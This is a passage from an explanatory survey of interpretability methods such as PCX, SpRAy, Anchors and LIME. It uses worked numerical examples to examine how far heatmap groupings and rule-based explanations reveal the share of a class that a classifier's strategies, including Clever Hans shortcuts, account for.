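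For each unit, Dreyer and colleagues display the image parts for which it was most relevant. The names of these concepts come from those examples, so "water" describes the strongest cases. The weaker cases could include something else, as with the buffer feature that also responded to "Buffy".

A prediction that is typical of its class can still be a Clever Hans error. When Dreyer and colleagues gave the class "carton" a single prototype, the prototype's most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole image. They also found a group of training images, far from this prototype, that showed cats in cartons. The network used the cats as evidence for "carton" and gave these images a high probability for that class. A user who checked only unusual predictions would have found the cats but missed the watermark.

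The likelihood also doesn't measure how common a strategy is. Suppose that, on a single concept, 95 per cent of a class belongs to a cloud with a standard deviation of 10 and 5 per cent to a distant cloud with a standard deviation of 0.5. The density is about 0.038 at the centre of the large cloud and 0.040 at the centre of the small one. A prediction at the centre of the small cloud therefore counts as slightly more ordinary, although the other strategy is 19 times as common. Watermarks could easily produce such a narrow cloud, since they look much the same in every image.

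Tests of PCX suggest that its shares are approximate. Dreyer and colleagues took eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and treated them as eight known strategies. PCX assigned new images to the right strategy 56, 67 and 71 per cent of the time for three networks, averaged over their layers. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and using the units' activations instead of their relevance was right 25 to 42 per cent of the time. Later layers generally did better than the average.

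Errors at this rate matter most for small groups. Suppose a strategy covers 2 per cent of a class, and the program assigns 70 per cent of images correctly and spreads its mistakes equally across the other seven groups. The small group keeps 1.4 percentage points of its own images and gains 4.2 points from the other groups, so it appears to cover 5.6 per cent of the class. Real mistakes probably occur mostly between similar strategies, which could make the distortion larger or smaller.

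PCX was better at detecting completely unfamiliar images than images of related animals. For networks trained on 200 bird species, it scored an image from an unrelated collection as more unusual than a familiar bird about 98 per cent of the time. For other networks tested with related animals, the figure was 71 to 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An existing method was slightly better than PCX at detecting images from unrelated collections for networks trained on two more general collections.

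### How many groups to look for

Both methods require choosing the number of groups, and that choice changes each group's share of the class. With one prototype for "American eagle", PCX combined eagles in flight with eagles on branches. With more prototypes, it separated flying birds, sitting birds and close-ups of heads. The cats in cartons got their own prototype only when the researchers increased the number. With fewer prototypes, a viewer would have seen no sign of these cats, even though the network and the images were the same.

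More prototypes allow finer distinctions, but Dreyer and colleagues found that prototypes calculated from different parts of the training data agreed less as their number grew. The method also estimates the shape of a cloud poorly from only a few images. They leave choosing the number of prototypes automatically to future work.

SpRAy chooses the number of groups from a jump in the eigenvalues, which may not be clear. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with four artificial groups of points whose centres are 2 apart. The jump after the fourth eigenvalue is obvious when each group has a standard deviation of 0.2 and still clear at 0.4. At 0.8 the groups overlap so much that the jump disappears. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by turning its intermediate results into a two-dimensional map for people to inspect. The map makes small groups easier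 to notice, but the viewer still has to decide where the boundaries between groups are.

A strategy can also be too rare for its heatmaps to form a separate group. In a class of 1,000, SpRAy links each heatmap to its seven nearest neighbours. If only five heatmaps show a particular strategy, each can link to only four others that show it, so at least three of its links go to heatmaps that show other strategies. With seven links per heatmap, a group needs at least eight heatmaps, or 0.8 per cent of the class, to be completely separate.

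In *Unpacking “Baby”*, Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025) compare groups within a class without starting from heatmaps. They group test images by the network's internal responses, again choosing the number of groups in advance. They then arrange four images from two groups in a mosaic, compute a heatmap for the class and measure the fraction of its relevance that falls on each group. They call the average over 25 mosaics dominance, and a value of 0.5 means that neither group receives more relevance.

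Even a tiny group can attract most of the relevance in a mosaic, so dominance doesn't measure a group's share of the class. But Santos and colleagues found that groups with low dominance tended to have far fewer counterparts in the training data. For example, a group might make up 20 per cent of the test images but only 2 per cent of the training images. Anyone reporting a group's share should therefore calculate it for both sets, since the difference may help explain why the network detects less evidence in that group's images.

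### Models trained without labels

Clever Hans errors also occur in unsupervised models, which learn from unlabeled data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that detect unusual inputs, such as a damaged product on an assembly line. It compared the highlighted pixels with the regions that people had marked as anomalies. Every model sometimes flagged an image for the wrong reason, and these reasons differed between models. Combining several models reduced the problem.

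*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) extended the analysis, again using LRP-based explanations, and concluded that such errors are widespread in unsupervised learning. They may matter more there because developers build many other systems on one unsupervised model, and those systems can inherit its faults. "Widespread" describes how many models make such errors, though, so a model that makes them on 1 per cent of its inputs would count as much as one that makes them on 90 per cent. To know what an example of such an error stands for, a user would still need to know the share of inputs on which that model makes it.

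### Strategies that the data do not contain

The analysis can find only strategies that the classifier uses on the images in the collection. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of such errors in many fields, notes that medical classifiers have relied on hospital identifiers and scanner properties. If every scan in a collection comes from one hospital, researchers won't see what the classifier does with another hospital's markings. Adding more scans from the same hospital would make the shares more precise but still wouldn't show this.

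In PASCAL VOC, the training and test photographs had the same kind of tag in about the same proportion, so researchers could discover the strategy from the test set. But the tag's share of a fifth is a poor guide to photographs from elsewhere. If researchers draw 1,000 photographs at random from a new source and none of the heatmaps highlights a tag, they can be 95 per cent confident that the classifier uses tags in less than about 0.3 per cent of photographs from that source. Even then, the classifier would still call a Ferrari a horse if someone added the tag to the photograph.

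## Rules that state how many cases they cover

Grouping heatmaps can show what share of a class a strategy accounts for, but people still have to work out which property of the highlighted region the classifier used. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a method that identifies the property and measures how widely it applies. An anchor is an if-then rule that explains one prediction by listing conditions under which the classifier nearly always makes the same prediction. One program labelled "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor was the presence of "not" and "bad". Another predicted that a person earned no more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor was that the person had never married and had no capital gain or loss.

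### Searching for a rule

Let f be the classifier, x the case to explain and A a rule that x satisfies. The program creates many altered versions of x, called z, and uses them to estimate two numbers:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A)

cov(A) = P(z satisfies A)

Precision is the fraction of altered cases satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as x. Coverage is the fraction of all altered cases that satisfy the rule. The user sets a precision threshold, 0.95 in most of the paper's examples, and the program looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet the threshold.

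A record with 12 properties has 4,096 possible rules, since each property can be in the rule or not, and a sentence of 30 words has more than a billion. The program therefore builds rules one condition at a time:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which every case satisfies, and makes a candidate rule from each available condition.
2. It estimates each candidate's precision by altering the case and running the classifier. Most of these runs go to the leading candidates and their closest rivals, until the program can tell them apart with enough confidence.
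3. It keeps the ten best candidates, adds another condition to each and repeats the comparison.
4. Among the rules that very probably meet the threshold, it returns the one with the greatest coverage.

Adding a condition can only reduce coverage, but it often raises precision. Suppose the rule "never married" has a precision of 0.85 and a coverage of 0.33, and adding "no capital gain or loss" raises precision to 0.96 and lowers coverage to 0.28. The program would accept the longer rule at a precision threshold of 0.95 but would need a third condition at 0.99. *ReasonX* (2026) found that, over 100 cases, stricter thresholds made the Anchors rules longer and less general.

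The program can always find a rule, because a list of all of x's properties guarantees the same prediction, but such a rule covers almost nothing besides x. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example close to this extreme. Their classifier gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor has nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country.

### From coverage to class share

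Precision tells a user what to expect when the rule applies. To find out how much of the class the rule describes, the user also needs the label frequency, which is the fraction of all cases that get the prediction:

class share = precision × coverage / label frequency

Suppose a rule covers 4 per cent of all cases with 95 per cent precision, and 20 per cent of all cases get the label it predicts. In a population of 10,000, the rule applies to 400 cases, and 380 of them are among the 2,000 that get the label. The rule therefore describes 19 per cent of the class (0.95 × 0.04 / 0.20). A rule with few exceptions can thus describe a minority of the class, and even perfect precision would raise the share only to 20 per cent.

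A rule with low coverage can still account for most of a class. If only 5 per cent of cases get the prediction, the same rule accounts for 76 per cent of the class. When a label is common, even an irrelevant rule can have high precision. If a bank's program approves 96 per cent of loans, the rule "the applicant was born on a weekday" would probably predict approval with about 96 per cent precision.

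Ribeiro and colleagues balanced three datasets between two labels, then measured precision and coverage on real test cases for three kinds of classifier. If half the test cases get each label, the averages imply roughly the following class shares.

| Prediction and classifier | Precision | Coverage | Class share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment, logistic regression | 99.7% | 28.6% | 57% |
| Income, boosted decision trees | 96.2% | 9.7% | 19% |
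| Rearrest after prison, neural network | 93.4% | 1.1% | 2% |

The precision figures are all high, but only the loan rules can plausibly be read as describing typical members of their class. The figures are averages over many rules, so an individual rule could cover much more or much less of its class.

### Altered cases and real ones

The formula works only if all three figures come from the same population. In the table, precision and coverage do, but the label frequency is assumed. During its search, however, Anchors estimates precision and coverage on altered versions of one case, which can differ greatly from real cases.

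In a table of personal records, the program keeps the values named in the rule and copies the rest of the row from someone else, so it could produce a record of a husband who has never married. In text, it replaces some words with similar words that are the same part of speech. One anchor for a system that answers questions about photographs was the word "What", because the system answered "dog" to nearly every altered question that began with it. One of those questions was "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" The rule exposes a flaw in the system, but its precision was partly measured on questions that nobody would ask.

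If the rule with 4 per cent coverage has 95 per cent precision on altered cases but only 50 per cent on real ones, its class share is 10 per cent instead of 19. The test results for tables are reassuring, since average precision on real cases was at least 93 per cent for every classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues did not repeat this test for text or images.

Errors in coverage can be much larger. Suppose the program keeps each word of a review with a probability of one half. Any rule that requires two particular words then holds in a quarter of the altered reviews, however rare those words are. The two words might appear together in only one real review in 1,000. If half of all reviews are positive and precision is 95 per cent, the class share calculated from the altered reviews is 47.5 per cent, while the true share is 0.19 per cent.

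*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) points out that, because of the way Anchors samples text, maximising coverage amounts to choosing the shortest rule. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software chooses the shortest rule because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and a collection of texts may not be available. Shorter rules tend to cover more texts, but a rule that requires only "resplendent" would cover fewer real reviews than one that requires both "not" and "bad".

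Even when the population is right, a rule with a precision below 1 doesn't identify its exceptions, so at 95 per cent precision any case the user cares about could be one of them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a rule with a precision of exactly 1 and some coverage always narrows down what the classifier could be. A rule with lower precision may not, unless the user already knows something that limits how the classifier can behave.

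### Testing whether people know when a rule applies

Ribeiro and colleagues developed Anchors partly because of a weakness in LIME, the method they introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME also alters the case many times. It then fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs, counting versions close to the original more heavily. This produces a short list of words or image patches, each with a weight for or against the prediction. The weights describe the classifier near one case but don't show how far that description extends. Someone who sees that "not" counted as positive in "not bad" might wrongly expect it to count as positive in "not good".

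To compare the two methods, the researchers recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted a classifier's output for income and for rearrest, using one type of explanation for each. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation and later a second. Before and after each round, they predicted the output for ten random test cases. They also predicted a system's answers to 20 questions about each of two photographs. The researchers told them to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

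The table shows the results after one explanation. The last two columns estimate how often people were confident and mistaken, calculated as the fraction of questions they answered times the fraction of those answers that were wrong.

| Task | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchor | Correct, LIME | Correct, anchor | Confident errors, LIME | Confident errors, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89% | 43% | 68% | 100% | 28% | 0% |
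| Rearrest | 55% | 25% | 98% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| First photograph | 72% | 32% | 58% | 93% | 30% | 2% |
| Second photograph | 54% | 27% | 76% | 99% | 13% | 0% |

The first photograph provides the clearest evidence that people applied LIME explanations too widely. Without an explanation, they were confidently wrong on about 15 per cent of questions, and seeing one LIME explanation doubled that share. For income, they were confidently wrong on about 36 per cent of questions before seeing any explanation, so many of their errors with LIME may reflect what they already believed.

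Anchors made people more accurate when they answered, but also more cautious about answering. LIME users answered so many more questions that they gave more correct answers in all four tasks. For income, they answered 61 per cent of all questions correctly, compared with 43 per cent for anchor users. Which result is better depends on how much harm a confident mistake would do. After users saw a second explanation, the advantage of anchors varied by task. Confident errors were about 8 per cent with either method for income, but 17 per cent with LIME and 2 per cent with anchors for rearrest.

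People with one anchor answered 43 per cent of the income questions, although the average income rule covered only about 8 to 11 per cent of test cases. Either the rules in the study were unusually general, or people also answered questions that their rule did not cover. The study asked only about individual cases, so it doesn't show whether people could estimate what share of a class a rule described.

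### Choosing which explanations to show

A rule for one case usually leaves most of the class unexplained, so users need several. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, which chooses a small set of explanations that together contain as many important properties as possible. For text, Wᵢⱼ is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of case i, and the importance of the word is

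Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The value of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words in it, counting each word once. An explanation therefore adds less when the set already contains some of its words, which is what "submodular" means. The program repeatedly adds the explanation that increases the total most, which guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible total.

Suppose a program explains 100 positive reviews and gives every word in an explanation a weight of 1. In 81 explanations the only word is "great", in 16 it is "funny", and each of the other three contains three words found nowhere else. The importance of "great" is 9, that of "funny" is 4, and that of each rare word is 1. A user who asks for five explanations gets one with "great", one with "funny" and all three unusual ones, so three of the five come from 3 per cent of the class. "Great" doesn't appear a second time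 because repeating it would add nothing to the total. An explanation with ten unique words would come first, because its value would be 10, compared with 9 for one with "great".

Submodular pick is meant to help users judge a classifier as a whole by showing them a few representative explanations. In this example the explanations would misrepresent the class, but the method is well suited to finding properties that a classifier shouldn't use, because someone who wants to remove those properties needs to see each one once, however common it is. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and found that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". They asked online workers to mark words for removal over three rounds. The workers removed an average of 200 words when submodular pick chose the explanations and 157 when the choice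 was random, and the resulting classifiers did better on new web pages.

For Anchors, the researchers changed the selection method to cover cases instead of properties, so the program picks the rules that together apply to as many validation cases as possible. For one classifier on the rearrest data, a rule for a random case covered 4.8 per cent of cases on average, while ten selected rules together covered about half. The selected rules are closer to a summary of the population, but their coverage can still be uneven between classes. If each label applies to half the cases, ten rules that cover 50 per cent of all cases could cover 90 per cent of one class and 10 per cent of the other. A user would need to know the share of each class that the rules cover, as well as the total.

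### Computing many rules

Selecting from many rules requires computing them first, which can be slow. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, found that Anchors took an average of 513 seconds to explain one prediction of a review's sentiment by the language model Llama 3 8B. Their method stores general, less precise rules from earlier cases. For a new case, it finds a similar earlier one, replaces each condition in its rule with the closest match in the new case, and adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. This reduced the average time to 59 seconds, so explaining 1,000 reviews one after another would take about 16 hours instead of six days.

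The faster rules were slightly narrower, with an average coverage of 0.09 instead of 0.10 and an average of 5.4 conditions instead of 4.3. Yu and colleagues define coverage on altered versions of each review, so a coverage of 0.10 does not mean a rule applies to 10 per cent of real reviews.

*ReasonX* takes its rules from a decision tree that imitates the classifier. It was roughly 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors, and its rules had higher average precision and coverage. But Anchors returns a rule for every case, while ReasonX found rules for fewer cases as the required precision rose. Its coverage rose at the same time, which the paper attributes to this drop in the number of cases with rules. The averages leave out the cases without a rule, which could well be the unusual ones.

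Rules for different predictions can also contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this possible but unlikely. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, repeated their experiments with four kinds of classifier on the same three datasets. They used a logic program to check whether any possible case could satisfy two rules with different predictions, and found such pairs in all 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. Between 0.25 and 9.4 per cent of the pairs of rules with different predictions conflicted.

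These percentages count pairs of rules, so they don't show how many real people two conflicting rules would apply to. If both rules cover 4 per cent of a population with 95 per cent precision, the exceptions to each make up 0.2 per cent of the population. Anyone covered by both rules must be an exception to at least one, so the overlap can be at most 0.4 per cent. If the real overlap were larger, at least one of the precision figures would be wrong for that population.

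### When a picture matches a patch

Anyone can check whether a rule such as "contains 'not' and 'bad'" applies to a review. For images, Anchors divides a picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and uses some of them as the rule. To estimate the rule's precision, the program keeps those patches in place and covers the rest with another picture. In one example, patches showing parts of a beagle were enough for a classifier to recognise the breed, even when the rest of the picture showed an underwater scene or a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues call these test images "quite unrealistic" and accept that explanations can't be compared across images with this approach.

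The coverage of such a rule depends on what counts as having the patch. Suppose the patch shows a robin's breast, and the classifier labels 1,000 of the 10,000 images in a collection "robin". The numbers in this example are invented.

| What counts as a match | Matching images | Labelled "robin" | Precision | Class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pixels | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.1% |
| A breast of similar colour and shape | 300 | 285 | 95% | 28.5% |
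| Any reddish area | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 80% |

The same patch could stand for a single image, a minority or most of the class, depending on how closely a new image must match it. Its precision also depends on this, and the program's estimate doesn't apply to looser matches because the program has tested only altered images that contain the original patch. Mann notes that it is often unclear how closely a new image must match an anchor.

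Submodular pick has a similar problem, because the program must detect when patches in two images show the same property. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing colours or other characteristics of the patches but left this to future work. Yu and colleagues match patches by the distance between the numbers that the explained model computes for them. They use this to apply a rule from one picture of a cat to another, for example by replacing one cat's ears with the other's. A researcher could count matches across a class this way, but would have to choose a maximum distance and measure precision again on real images.

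Describing images by concepts instead of patches makes counting easier. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) measures how many of the images that show a particular behaviour an explanation applies to. If the behaviour is giving the label "robin", this measure is directly the share of the predicted class that the explanation covers. For each of the four behaviours studied, at least one version of the method could cover every image with five explanations or fewer. Coverage was uneven, with a few explanations having high coverage and many applying to only a handful of images.
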